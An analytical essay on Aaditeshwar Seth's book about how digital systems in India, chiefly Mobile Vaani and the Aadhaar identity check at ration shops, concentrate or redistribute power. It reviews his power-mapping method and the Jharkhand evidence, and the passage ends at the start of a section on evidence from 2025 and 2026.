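# Aaditeshwar Seth's Account of Power and Disempowerment in "Technology and (Dis)Empowerment"

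## The book, its author and the two projects it argues from

Aaditeshwar Seth is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi) and a co-founder of Gram Vaani, a social enterprise that runs voice-based media services for poor communities in rural India. In *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment*, Seth (2022) sets out a theory of why digital systems so often strengthen people who already hold power, even when the systems' makers wanted the opposite. He draws much of his argument from two Indian projects. He treats Mobile Vaani, the telephone service that Gram Vaani built, as a partial success, and Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, mostly as a warning.

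Seth took his doctorate at the University of Waterloo, and in 2009 he joined IIT Delhi and co-founded Gram Vaani. His field is information and communication technologies for development (ICTD), and in 2022 SIGCHI, the computer-human interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave him its Social Impact Award. Seth writes on his faculty page that he began with a strong belief that letting people create and share information "can set many things right in the world". He then found that inequality, corruption and a shortage of capital could stop even successful projects from growing, and later began to worry about the vested interests of the people who design and manage the systems. The book grew out of that worry. Most of his research has since moved to software that helps rural communities manage natural resources and adapt to climate change.

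### The puzzle and the claim

Seth opens the preface by complaining, as many critics of the industry do, that technologists put their energy into better advertising predictions and more addictive products in a world full of poverty and environmental damage. His harder question is about the minority who do try to help: "How do well-meaning technologists end up building systems that harm people?" He says he has run into this question for nearly a decade and a half in teaching, research and running Gram Vaani.

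In a summary on the IIT Delhi website, Seth writes that the role of technology should be to overturn unjust social structures and so empower the weak and oppressed. He draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about structural injustice, meaning harm that comes from ordinary social rules and institutions and not only from individual wrongdoers. Seth thinks that merely trying to avoid making injustice worse tends to fail, because people with money, skill and connections get more out of almost any new tool and can often commission tools for their own ends. As a result, projects that are not designed to promote equality often reproduce existing inequality.

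Seth's account is openly normative. Tim Unwin, the geographer who wrote the foreword, counts 178 uses of the word "should" in the book's 220 pages. Unwin is a friendly reader, and Seth cites his view that technologists should design for the poor alone. Seth also insists that he is not criticizing technology itself, which he credits with "significant progress" towards a healthier and more connected world. He wants to know what shapes its outcomes and how technologists and society can control them, but he does not claim to offer a recipe.

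The book has eleven chapters. After an introduction and a survey of contemporary problems, Seth asks what "social good" means and finds the phrase ambiguous, using microfinance as one example. He then considers what ethics can contribute to a project, and uses Mobile Vaani to argue that good design is not enough, because problems also arise once people start using a system. In the sixth chapter he proposes the goal he favors, power-based equality, which means reducing differences in power among everyone a project affects. Next he discusses what keeps technologists from pursuing this goal, chiefly companies' profit motive and states' desire for social control, and what technologists can do about it. This part ends with 17 questions for them to ask about their own work. The last long chapter is about media and democracy, since Seth believes that technologists can only hold to such values in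 a society that argues openly about them. A conclusion and an epilogue follow.

Emerald Publishing released the book on 29 August 2022 and keeps most of the chapters behind a paywall. Seth makes the preface, foreword and introduction available free, and offers to email his own electronic copy to anyone who asks. Three of his earlier papers are open access. In *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (Seth, 2019), he tells the story of Mobile Vaani and asks who could make companies and states take responsibility for their systems. *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects* (Seth, 2019) contains the fullest open-access statement of his theory of power. In *The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (Seth, 2020), he uses Mobile Vaani again to argue that running a system well matters as much as designing it well.

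Seth's book appears to incorporate much of this material. Its index entries for pages 85 to 101 closely follow the headings of the 2020 paper, and those for pages 76 to 80 and 116 to 128 resemble the case analyses and power-mapping method of *Ethical Underpinnings*. This doesn't prove that the text is the same, and Seth had two or three years to revise it. The papers are therefore strong evidence of his views in 2019 and 2020, and good but less certain evidence of what the book says.

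### Why technologists, and why they need a stated end

Seth uses "technologists" broadly. In his 2022 guest post for ICTworks, *A Call to Technologists on Technology and (Dis)Empowerment*, he includes the designers who conceive computing systems, the scientists and engineers who build them, the managers who direct their deployment and the students training for any of these jobs.

Seth gives three reasons for writing to technologists rather than to regulators. As a teacher, he wants to persuade computer science students that they cannot hand their morality over to regulators or markets, and that they have a duty to shape those institutions. As a practitioner, he has learned that a system needs steering for as long as it runs, so whoever runs it is responsible for steering it. He also thinks technologists are in an unusually strong position to change things. In the abstract of a talk at the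 University of Oslo, he partly blames their neglect of this responsibility on a curriculum that leaves out critical thinking about technology and society.

These reasons rest on an argument by elimination, which *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes* spells out. Investors want profit, so markets will deliver social benefit only by accident. Most of the big platforms are close to global monopolies, so competition is unlikely to discipline them. The state may not regulate large technology providers because it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them, and Seth doubts that regulation can keep pace with technical change anyway. That leaves the people who make the systems and the people who use them.

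An argument by elimination depends on how well it rules out each alternative, and Seth's case against relying on regulation is thin. He raises the concern that there is no strong evidence that regulators can keep up, but this is not evidence that they can't. He also still sees a role for regulators, since he wants technologists to help shape regulatory institutions. A fairer reading is that he considers outside rules too slow and too easily captured to be enough on their own.

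Seth's confidence that technologists will respond rests on a view of human nature he takes from Karl Marx, that people want their labor to produce things that are genuinely useful to others, without coercing anyone or treating anyone as an instrument. Seth argues that technologists, as workers themselves, will sooner or later want this from their own work. He calls this more than a hope, though the support he offers in his summary is philosophical.

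Seth first asks technologists to state what a project is for. He says many projects leave their ends vague and adopt general ethical statements about means, such as protecting privacy, obtaining consent and doing no harm. He compares such a project to a ship without a compass, which can avoid the rocks and still arrive somewhere nobody should want to go. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a prohibition rules out some options but does not rank the ones that remain.

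The 2020 paper describes a mobile-money company that wants to reduce fraud against customers who are not comfortable with technology. Some staff propose financial literacy workshops, others want software that detects fraud, and others would do nothing and let customers learn from experience. Seth uses the case to show why teams need common values, but it also illustrates how a commitment to equality differs from a rule against doing harm. The rule gives little basis for choosing among the proposals, since the company itself defrauds nobody, whereas a commitment to equality counts against doing nothing because that leaves the loss with the customers least able to avoid it.

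Seth finds the same gap in more careful ethical methods. Some writers on design suggest that designers use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and imagine they could be any one of their users. Seth objects, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people who start behind may need extra resources to catch up, which a designer who treats every user alike will not provide. Even an unbiased design can therefore leave less skilled users further behind unless someone also trains them.

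A good defence of "do no harm" is that people who disagree about ends can still accept it, which is why such rules are popular. A company, a ministry and a village council will seldom agree on which social structures are unjust. Seth responds that society has to settle the values democratically, which explains why a book addressed to engineers finishes with public debate and the media. But stating an end doesn't guarantee a good result either, since by his own account Aadhaar had a respectable stated end.

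### How Mobile Vaani works

Gram Vaani started Mobile Vaani in 2012 in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where its first contacts were human rights activists working in rural districts. The team chose voice because many people there could not read well. It chose telephones over community radio because radio licenses came slowly and the law limited a station's reach to 10 to 15 kilometers.

To use the service, a person dials its number and hangs up before the call is answered. Indians call this a "missed call", and it costs nothing. The system then calls back, so the caller doesn't pay for that call either. The caller uses the keypad to browse a list of audio messages or to record a new one. Engineers call this interactive voice response (IVR). It works on the simplest handset and needs no internet connection. People use it to complain about a public service, pass on local news, ask a question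 about crops or sing a folk song.

No recording goes out until a moderator has listened to it. Moderators reject recordings that are hard to hear, rude or blatantly false. They also clean up the sound, add tags and decide the order in which callers hear the messages. This gives them a good deal of influence, and in 2019 Gram Vaani still did the moderation centrally. Seth explains that most volunteers lacked the time, computer experience and steady internet access to moderate, and that the team hoped to hand the task over to them later.

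The other half of the system is its volunteers, who travel between villages to show people how the service works, report local news, and follow up with officials about complaints that callers have recorded. The team first tried paying users to train others, but gave up when people claimed payment for phone numbers they had got from mobile shops and spam lists.

Organizing the volunteers took longer. Mobile Vaani began as a single service for the whole state, with a handful of field staff trying to coordinate dozens of volunteers. Many volunteers left when they found out how small the stipend was. Gram Vaani then split the service into district chapters, each with its own phone number, and grouped each district's volunteers into a club. Each club elects a coordinator and meets monthly. Members share a payment that depends on the number of active users, and each earns extra for good recordings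 and village events. Seth reports that departures fell to almost zero and that Gram Vaani had set up the model in thirty local chapters by 2020.

### What Aadhaar does at a ration shop

Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that an Indian government agency issues to residents after recording their biometric data, such as fingerprints, and some personal details in a central database. The government launched it in 2010 and has since issued more than a billion numbers. The India Forum (2026) quotes the official argument that, without a proper identity system, every welfare scheme had "lots of ghost and duplicate beneficiaries", meaning names with no real person behind them and people who collected twice. Seth notes a second stated aim, to give an accepted identity to poor people who had missed out on benefits because they lacked documents. Opponents began challenging Aadhaar in court on privacy grounds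 in 2012. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld mandatory Aadhaar for delivering welfare to the poor (Singh 2019).

Seth most often examines it at the ration shop. India's Public Distribution System (PDS) supplies subsidized food through local shopkeepers. A customer places a finger on a reader, which sends the print over the internet to be checked against the central record. If the print matches and the household has an entitlement, the shopkeeper hands over the food. If the match or the connection fails, the customer may go home with nothing. Such failures are not rare. *Are You Deploying Technologies of Disempowerment?*, an August 2020 guest post on ICTworks, names fingerprint failure as the largest single source of errors in Aadhaar checks for rations and cash withdrawals. For Seth, the important point is that the shopkeeper gains when the machine fails.

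Seth knows Mobile Vaani better than Aadhaar because he helped build it, and he describes it with the detail and partiality one would expect from an insider. For Aadhaar he relies on published criticism, above all by the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, whom he thanks in the book's acknowledgements for helping to shape Gram Vaani's work and vision. Their findings may well be right, but Seth is comparing a founder's account of his own project with critics' accounts of someone else's.

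### Three places where disempowerment arises

In the ICTworks post, Seth attributes disempowerment to the political economy of technology, the "socio-technical interface" and the design itself.

He uses "political economy" to mean the incentives and beliefs under which states and companies decide what to build. In his account, money goes to applications that let some people accumulate wealth by dispossessing others, and a general optimism about technology keeps people from questioning those applications. His essay *Technology and (dis)empowerment*, which shares the book's title, goes further, arguing that technologies that rest on the assumptions of a neoliberal, market-led order can do no better than that order does.

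The socio-technical interface is the area where a technology meets the habits, inequalities and institutions of the people who use it. Problems arise there because designers, including Seth himself, believe they can predict how a system will behave in the world. In 2012 he and his colleagues had a clear list of the ways in which Mobile Vaani would bring about social development, and Seth writes that they "were wrong" to assume events would follow it.

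The most familiar faults are design faults, such as incomplete records, invasions of privacy, algorithms with unfair objectives, and interfaces that some people cannot use. Seth thinks ethical methods can help with these but are not enough on their own.

A single event can involve all three causes. Suppose the fingerprint reader at a ration shop rejects a genuine customer. The false rejection is a design fault. Nobody in the village has the authority to correct it, and this becomes clear only at the interface, when a hungry person is standing at the counter. The decision to roll the system out across a country before fixing such faults belongs to the political economy. Seth's list sorts these causes but doesn't weigh them. Their relative weight matters a great deal to an appeal addressed to technologists, because an engineer may be able to improve a fingerprint matcher, while changing what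 a ministry or an investor wants takes another kind of power.

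## What power and disempowerment mean, and how Seth maps them

Seth defines power as an actor's ability to keep influencing its surroundings as it wishes. He takes the definition from Karl Deutsch, an MIT political scientist who wrote about government as a system of communication and control, and cites Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024) describes that book as one of Deutsch's most significant contributions. Seth published the definition and a method for applying it in *Ethical Underpinnings* (2019), then devoted 27 pages of his book to the goal he favors in *Ensuring Power-based Equality* (2022).

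### Power that survives its own use

Seth defines power as the ability to "continue to" influence one's environment. Seth explains that an actor has this ability when using it doesn't lead others to challenge or reduce it. Suppose a shopkeeper cheats a customer once and loses his license. He influenced his surroundings but had little power in this sense. If he could cheat the same customer every month because nobody in the village could do anything about it, he would have a great deal of power.

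Seth argues that powerful people keep their position partly by not spreading skills and opportunities, and by not encouraging the kinds of cooperation that would let weaker people challenge them. Companies also use their money to hold down wages, argue for lighter regulation and shape what the media report, which helps them keep that money.

In Seth's account, people and organizations can have power, and so can a government procedure that everyone has to follow or a social media algorithm that steers what users do. This stretches the definition, which refers to an actor's will, because an algorithm has only the objectives somebody gave it. One could reasonably say the power belongs to whoever chose those objectives. Seth's wider usage is still helpful when a system keeps constraining people although nobody present is deciding anything, as when a fingerprint reader rejects a customer and the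 shopkeeper can't overrule it.

Seth considers a project disempowering if it reinforces unequal power or creates new power for a few people or for the technology itself. People can therefore receive a service and lose power at the same time. Seth points out that a ration shop owner can use a machine failure to refuse food, or can hand the food over as a special favor. The favored customer still gets her food, but she now depends on his goodwill for something she is entitled to. Seth worries that this dependence will carry over into the rest of village life, where the local elite may exploit it.

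Empowerment is the opposite change, in which people who had little power gain enough to make claims on or resist those who had more. Seth's examples include farmers who learn the market price of their crop and can then bargain with traders. If power has to last, a complaint channel that officials must keep answering empowers people more than one complaint that happens to succeed.

Seth's goal of power-based equality is to reduce differences in power among everyone a project affects, directly or indirectly. Egalitarians disagree about what to equalize, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists wealth, welfare and power as candidates. Seth chooses power because he sees unequal power behind failures that otherwise look unrelated, such as a rigid welfare system, a social network full of false news and a microfinance lender that never trains its borrowers. He bases this diagnosis on examples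 and doesn't test it against other explanations, such as incompetence or lack of money.

Seth also states the goal in a weaker and a stronger form. In the abstract of the 2019 paper, the goal is restraint, meaning that a project should not reinforce inequalities of power. In his 2022 summary, he wants technology to bring about equality by removing "unjust hegemonic structures". A payment app that left everyone's relative power unchanged would meet the weaker goal but do nothing toward the stronger one. The stronger form fits better with his complaint about projects that have only rules of restraint, but it requires much more of an engineer.

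### What Seth takes from other thinkers

Seth takes from Iris Marion Young the idea that justice should show people how to remove the processes that cause structural injustice, which shifts attention away from culprits. For example, replacing a dishonest shopkeeper does little good if customers still cannot challenge a refusal, because his successor will have the same opportunity to cheat them.

Seth finds a similar argument in Amartya Sen, who puts it in terms of freedoms, but he makes more use of Sen's criticism of John Rawls. Part of that criticism concerns the need for extra resources, which Seth connects with measures such as affirmative action. Sen also objects that a veil of ignorance hides the users' present situation from the designer, including who is poor, who can read and who has a relative in the district office. Seth wants designers to start by writing those facts down.

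Tim Unwin holds that technologists should design only for the poor. In his other 2019 essay, Seth took a milder position, asking for poor and marginalized people to be the "primary users" of technology. Both positions concern whom technologists should serve, which is not the same as power-based equality. A company could build a service used only by poor people and still make them dependent on the company, so Seth also needs a goal that covers the relationship between users and owners.

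Seth takes the idea of hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. As Seth reads him, propaganda and dominant ideas can keep people from seeing how others exploit them. For example, a customer who thinks of her ration as the shopkeeper's kindness is unlikely to complain when he withholds it. Seth draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault for the idea that knowledge helps people question whether power is legitimate and resist forms of discipline that work because people don't notice them. This is a hopeful reading of Foucault, since knowledge also helps whoever does the disciplining. Seth acknowledges this elsewhere in the 2019 paper, citing an article by Flyverbom, Christensen and Hansen on how powerful people can use transparency to watch and control others.

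In the foreword to Seth's book, Unwin remarks that Seth is Indian but "draws heavily on European literature", and lists Marx, Foucault, Manuel Castells, Bruno Latour and Gramsci. Unwin means this as praise for a book that crosses boundaries, but theories written about European factories, prisons and parties may miss something in Seth's Indian cases. The 2019 paper mentions caste in a remark that Mobile Vaani's volunteers identified more strongly with their own class, caste or gender than with others. Seth doesn't develop caste there into a separate account of how power works in a village.

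Development organizations have their own vocabulary for power, which Seth also adopts. They distinguish four expressions of it, and all four can occur at a ration shop:

- **Power-over** is the ability to make others do or accept something. The shopkeeper has it when he decides who gets food after a failed fingerprint check.
- **Power-to** is the ability to do what one wants. A customer has it if she can get her own record corrected.
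- **Power-with** comes from acting together, as when several refused households go to the district office as a group.
- **Power-within** is people's confidence that they can act. A customer gains it when she comes to believe that she has a right to the food and can insist on it.

The same vocabulary distinguishes visible power, such as written rules, from the hidden power to set an agenda and the invisible power of ideology and custom. It also distinguishes three settings in which people use power: officials may decide in private, they may invite others to take part, or people with little power may create a space of their own. Community groups use PowerCube and NetMap to discuss and record these power relationships. Seth finds these tools useful for describing power, but he wants a model that can also identify harmful arrangements and track how they change.

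### How to draw a map of power

Seth builds his model from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and from systems thinking, which treats a system as a whole made of interacting parts. The mapper first lists the actors, which may be people, organizations, groups or technologies, and then the resources each actor has, such as information, know-how or the right to veto a decision. Activities are what actors do for one another, and they can use up or produce resources. Decision functions are the rules that determine whether an activity goes ahead, given the resources of the actors involved.

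Seth's map of Aadhaar has three actors: the person, the identity system and the welfare service. The person brings know-how, such as how to correct a misspelled name. One decision function makes passing the identity check depend on that know-how. Another releases the benefit only if the person has passed the check and is entitled to it. In this map, know-how is a condition for receiving food, although it isn't written into any law.

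Seth draws other situations in pairs for comparison. One pair contrasts a group where anyone can post messages with one where access depends on a reputation built from other users' feedback. In another, officials can refuse benefits or demand bribes until local media report the abuse and put pressure on the courts or higher officials. A third pair compares an income support scheme that helps skilled people most with one that also trains less skilled people.

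Seth then looks for three warning signs:

- **Power concentrated in a few nodes.** On the map this often looks like a star, with everyone depending on the actor in the middle. Measures of how well a network survives the loss of a node or link can help to find such actors.
- **Unequal resources.** If some actors begin with much more know-how, money or discretion, the project will probably widen the gap.
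- **No regulatory loop.** A regulatory loop is a link through which people affected by a powerful actor's decisions can check that actor. On the map it appears as a cycle, because a path leads from the powerful actor to others and back again.

The aim of mapping power is to compare designs before anyone builds them and to track power once a project is running. Seth doesn't claim that a map predicts behavior, though he thinks others could add equations and simulate one. He sketches such a model for a community media service. Its influence grows with its number of users, its credibility with the accuracy of its decisions about what to publish, and trust in it with every grievance it helps to settle. Together, these determine whether it can put effective pressure on officials. Writing this down left Seth with questions, such as how much credibility is enough and whether it grows steadily or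 exponentially. He thinks a model is useful because it exposes such gaps.

Seth's method resembles actor-network theory, associated with Latour, which also describes links among actors. As Seth presents it, that theory explains why some networks hold together by looking at whether the actors' interests align. He objects that it neither models a system's overall objectives nor defines patterns that lead to unequal power. The capabilities approach, associated with Sen, is closer to his concern with resources, since it focuses on whether people have the capabilities they need to use an opportunity. Seth objects that it offers no way to model regulatory loops. The loop is therefore his clearest addition to the two approaches, because a skilled person may still have no way to make an official respond.

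### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the warning signs work. Suppose 100 households are entitled to rations at a shop. The fingerprint check accepts 90, and 4 more know how to correct their records, which leaves 6 locked out. If neighbors and volunteers can help half of those 6, 3 are still locked out.

| | Fingerprint check alone | With neighbors and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
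| Households served | 94 | 97 |
| Households locked out | 6 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | High: everyone depends on one identity system | Still high: helpers can get records corrected, but everyone depends on the same system |
| Distribution of resources | Unequal: only some households know how to correct a record | Less unequal: helpers share their know-how, but not with everyone |
| Regulatory loop | None: nobody can challenge the system's operators | None: helpers can comply on a household's behalf but cannot make the operators answer |

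The helpers halve the number of households that go without, but the only clear improvement is in the distribution of resources. Even the 90 households that pass without trouble remain dependent, since all 100 could go home with nothing if the shop's connection failed. Reducing that dependence would require a second way to get the food, such as letting volunteers vouch for a household when the reader doesn't work. A regulatory loop would require a separate mechanism, such as a complaint that the operators have to answer by a certain date.

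The helpers also gain some power, because a household may now depend on their goodwill. Seth observes that many people already rely on social workers and officials to fix mistakes in their Aadhaar data. He criticizes the system's designers for leaving this help informal, which creates security risks, instead of giving trusted intermediaries a proper role.

In *A New Paradigm to Accommodate Ethical Foundations in the Design and Management*, a longer version of the 2019 paper, Seth makes a different comparison, in which the village with helpers has no Aadhaar. Because this changes two things at once, it cannot separate the value of the helpers from the harm done by the identity check. Keeping the check and adding only the helpers gives a less dramatic result, but it is more useful to an engineer who cannot abolish Aadhaar.

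### When to give power to an algorithm

Seth argues that people should give technology the power to make decisions only when doing so reduces inequality of power in the wider system, including between the technology and its users, between its owners and its users, and among the users themselves. He has in mind systems like Aadhaar, which decides whose identity to accept, and Facebook, which decides what speech to allow. People need explanations of such decisions and a way to appeal them.

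He illustrates the condition with software that uses sensors, satellite images and other large datasets to advise farmers. Its advice can be wrong if it lacks data about local conditions or was developed for a different region. Seth therefore wants it to explain its recommendations, accept local knowledge from farmers and leave the decision to them. The software's owners could also pass farmers' data to traders or insurers, who would then have an advantage in dealing with those farmers. Seth suggests that paying farmers for their data might offset some of the owners' power. If only large farmers can afford the system, it will increase inequality among farmers even if its advice is excellent.

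Suppose the software helps small farmers bargain with traders but makes them dependent on the company that runs it. Inequality falls in one relationship and rises in another, and Seth doesn't explain whether the condition requires it to fall in all of them or only on balance. Taken literally, the condition also excludes a system that would raise every farmer's harvest equally, because their relative power wouldn't change. Seth could reply that the farmers may still use such a system for advice and make the decision themselves. That reply works for crops, where a farmer has days to think, but less well for decisions that people need a machine to make quickly or in very large numbers.

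### Where the method runs short

The biggest practical weakness is that Seth provides no measure of equality. He proposes choosing the design that "appears to favour" more equal power, and expects others can develop numerical measures later. Until they do, two careful people could draw the same map and disagree about which design is better. Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, separates a theory of power relations from a theory of empowerment, a distinction that would help here. In the worked example, three more households can get their food, so they are able to do more, but their relationship to the people who run the identity system hasn't changed. A single measure of power could easily hide this difference.

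Seth also gives no rule for when the warning signs conflict, as they do in his own examples. A reputation system lets users check one another, but it also creates a new unequal resource, because people with high reputations gain more access than newcomers. Local media can restrain officials only if the media have enough influence for officials to care, so building that regulatory loop means creating another powerful actor, which someone then has to check. A mapper who drew that actor honestly would see the problem, but Seth's method gives no guidance on how much concentrated power to accept in return for a working check.

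A loop on the map can also be worthless in practice, such as a complaint line that nobody answers. Seth recognizes that mappers should ask whether loops are strong enough, but answering that requires evidence about how officials respond, which the map doesn't contain.

Seth cites a deeper objection from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in a 1973 article on planning that systems thinking and cybernetics cannot adequately model complex social problems. They called these problems "wicked", meaning that planners can never settle them for good and have to solve them again and again. Seth replies that users of his method should keep this view in mind, look for the limits of their models and improve the models, possibly by making them more complex or more specific to a place.

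That reply does not adequately answer Rittel and Webber, who doubted that better models would be enough. Seth answers them better in his broader theory, where he insists that a technology needs correction for as long as people use it. Expecting a map to be wrong and redrawing it as one learns is compatible with the idea that social problems need solving repeatedly.

Seth's mapping method doesn't settle disagreements about what the problem is. Aadhaar's official defenders start from the "ghost" names on welfare lists. On their map, the fingerprint reader could itself be a regulatory loop, because it stops a shopkeeper from collecting food in the name of a customer who doesn't exist. Seth starts from the customer whom the fingerprint reader rejects, and sees a system that nobody can challenge. The method can't be used to choose between these maps until someone has decided whose power most needs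 checking.

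## How states, markets and technology companies concentrate power

In *Ethical Underpinnings*, Seth describes three patterns behind concentrated power. States simplify people to administer them. Lightly regulated competition among unequal people rewards those who are already ahead. Capital gathers in a few hands, and its owners use it to weaken regulation. His book *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* also has a chapter on "constraining structures and ideologies".

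### Three patterns that feed one another

Seth takes the first pattern from James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied how governments replaced local customs with standard measures, land registers and permanent surnames. These made a population legible, so that distant officials could tax it, conscript it or send it food. Scott warned against what he called high modernism, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign society from such simplified records. In one of Seth's examples, the Indian government imposed a standard blueprint on a set of rural internet kiosks. Operators had little freedom to add services or improvise around technical faults, and several kiosks became unsustainable. Seth gave Kannaiah (2025) a newer example in *Tech should be for empowerment, not exclusion*. Village health workers record vaccinations and shortages for planners higher up, but the data doesn't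 come back to them in a form that would help them call families before the next vaccination day.

The second pattern is the belief that competition with little regulation gives everyone an equal chance. Seth objects that people don't start out equal. If every shopkeeper in a district can join the same online market, the one who already keeps good accounts and can borrow cheaply will probably take customers from the rest. Seth also links this pattern to enthusiasm for cash transfers and universal basic income, because these policies support individuals instead of collective efforts. That example is doubtful by his own standard, since a family with cash can buy grain anywhere and no longer depends on the ration dealer.

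Seth relies on Karl Marx for the third pattern. Marx argued that large firms can produce more cheaply than small ones, drive them out of business and absorb them. Seth adds that the winners then use their wealth to resist rules that would make competition fairer.

Each pattern helps produce the next. Once a state has registered people and their transactions, companies can do business with people they previously couldn't identify or assess. This creates wealth, and unequal competition concentrates it. The owners of that wealth draw public attention away from regulation, and the inequality that remains gives them an advantage in later competition.

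India's push for cashless payments fits most of this sequence. In 2016 the government withdrew the country's two highest-value banknotes, partly to encourage payments that leave a digital record. Paytm, a private payments company, benefited at once, as Sen, Chhillar and colleagues (2019) note in *An Attempt at Using Mass Media Data to Analyze the Political Economy*. The last step is less dependable, because a company can profit from a state's policy and still be constrained by its regulators. In 2024 India's central bank ordered Paytm's banking affiliate to stop taking deposits.

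In his summary of the book, Seth also draws on Harry Braverman and David Noble to explain how technology serves powerful people. Braverman argued in the 1970s that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, which leaves workers with less skill and less bargaining power. Noble studied automatic machine tools in American factories. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, while another, numerical control, let engineers write the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved control off the shop floor. Seth's three patterns mostly explain who gains from an existing technology, while Braverman and Noble help to explain why one design is chosen over another.

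### The alliance of state, companies and media

In *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes*, Seth suggests three reasons why a state might ally with large technology companies. It can use their platforms for surveillance and propaganda. Its politicians can promise voters quick change through technology that spreads fast. Light regulation and new industries, like the one around Aadhaar, create opportunities for rent-seeking, or making money through political favor instead of by producing something.

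In return, companies get a customer big enough to justify heavy investment, and the media spread the optimism that makes voters accept the policy. Seth thinks the Indian media may do this by choice. Writing for ICTworks in 2022, he described state and market as "unified in their propaganda of technology optimism".

His research group looked for signs of this alliance in the press. Sen and colleagues collected articles about four policies from seven English-language newspapers, going back to 2011. Their software identified the people named, rated statements as positive or negative, and sorted articles by topic. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the software rated 75–79% of the statements and sorted 74–78% of the articles correctly. The percentages below are shares of all coverage of named people and organizations.

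| Policy | Articles | Ruling party (BJP) | Businesspeople | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | 12,809 | 24.8% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Cashless payments | 18,315 | 57.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Digital India (internet access) | 12,412 | 78.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| E-governance (online services) | 4,853 | 57.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Ministers and business leaders mostly praised the policies. The newspapers gave more space to matters such as smart cities and Aadhaar enrollment centers than to problems at ration shops.

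Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its figures support. It describes coverage of academics as negligible for all four policies, but on Aadhaar they received about ten times as much coverage as businesspeople. It also lists court cases about Aadhaar among the neglected topics, although it ranks them second for coverage. The results for cashless payments and e-governance are almost identical for every group, which suggests a copying error.

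The optimism has other explanations, too. The opposition Congress party had started three of the four policies, so both main parties had reason to praise them, and English-language papers write for middle-class readers. The dominance of politicians is the study's most secure finding. A related study by the group, *Studying the discourse on economic policies in India using mass media*, found that parliament tended to focus on procedure.

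### How a failed fingerprint gives the dealer discretion

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes how the Aadhaar check worked in Jharkhand. Each household had to use one specific shop. After three failed fingerprint scans, a customer could ask for a one-time password by text message, but this required a phone, and the state provided no manual override. The fingerprint machine was supposed to print a receipt and read the transaction aloud, but customers often reported getting no receipt or hearing nothing, and dealers could turn the volume down.

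A dealer who wanted to keep a sack of rice could therefore blame the machine, and the customer had no other shop to try. People rarely used the official complaint procedures and generally thought them ineffective. This supports Seth's claim that authentication failures give dealers discretion, but they already had plenty of it before Aadhaar. Officials seldom audited dealers' paper ledgers, and some dealers kept customers' ration cards. Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that 44% of Jharkhand's subsidized grain was diverted in 2011–12.

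A large part of the government's case is that requiring a fingerprint for every sale makes it harder for a dealer to invent customers and lets the state compare what he sold with what it sent him. Officials also point to lower spending after programs adopted Aadhaar. Khera replies that spending also falls when genuine recipients go without, and has argued that compulsory Aadhaar "undermines the right to life". She, Drèze and others described the result as "pain without gain" after surveying about 1,000 households in 32 Jharkhand villages and finding exclusion as high as 20% where every sale required a biometric check.

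### What the Jharkhand experiment found

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state to randomize the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. This let them separate the machines' effect from other differences between places more easily than a village survey could. The state introduced the machines in 87 sub-districts from August 2016 and waited until the following spring to introduce them in the other 45. The researchers surveyed 3,840 ration recipients once before the rollout and three times afterwards, and compared what the recipients received with official records of the food sent. Their sample represents 15.1 million people.

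The fingerprint check alone brought no measurable saving. Spending and leakage hardly changed, while collecting rations cost recipients 17% more, partly because they made twice as many wasted trips. The chance of getting no rations in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people, though the statistical evidence for this average increase is fairly weak. The harm fell mainly on the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, which tended to be poorer and less educated. Their chance of getting no rations rose by ten percentage points.

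In July 2017 the government began the next stage, which it had hoped would save money. It deducted from each dealer's delivery the stock he should still have had according to the machine's records. Over four months the value of food it sent out fell by 17%. About half of this was a reduction in leakage, and the other half was food that recipients would otherwise have received. This estimate is less reliable than the first because the state made the change everywhere at once. In total, 1.5–2 million people lost their rations at some point during the two reforms. Recipients also gave fingerprints for more grain than they took home, since the scanner could confirm their identity but not how much grain they received.

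These results complicate Seth's account of who gained power. Dealers who got the machines early reported 18% lower profits and expected the bribe for a shop license to fall by 72%. The reform therefore weakened dealers relative to the state, but they could still pass much of their loss on to customers, who had even less power. Protests by dealers and customers made the government suspend the deductions after four months, but it brought them back the following year.

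Muralidharan and colleagues blame the state's management of the change more than the technology. Dealers had already sold or lost much of the stock that the state now deducted. They estimate that writing off this old stock would have removed about three-quarters of the leakage without taking food from recipients. They also point to Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric welfare payments over several years and let officials pay people whose scans failed. J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, which covers 8,000 households there, reports that the system reduced corruption.

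This supports Seth's argument for careful management better than his argument that a centralized identity system is disempowering by design. But the Jharkhand estimate concerns a policy the state never tried. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, called the economists' public summary of their findings misleading and argued that the brief period of deductions doesn't change the diagnosis of pain without gain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in a reply also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, defended their method and noted that their critics didn't dispute most of the findings. Both sides accept that the fingerprint check alone did harm without reducing leakage.

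### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In his 2025 interview with Kannaiah, Seth described similar rigidity in India's rural jobs program. Workers had to log attendance at fixed hours, although women in particular often needed flexible hours. Failed photo uploads also delayed workers' pay.

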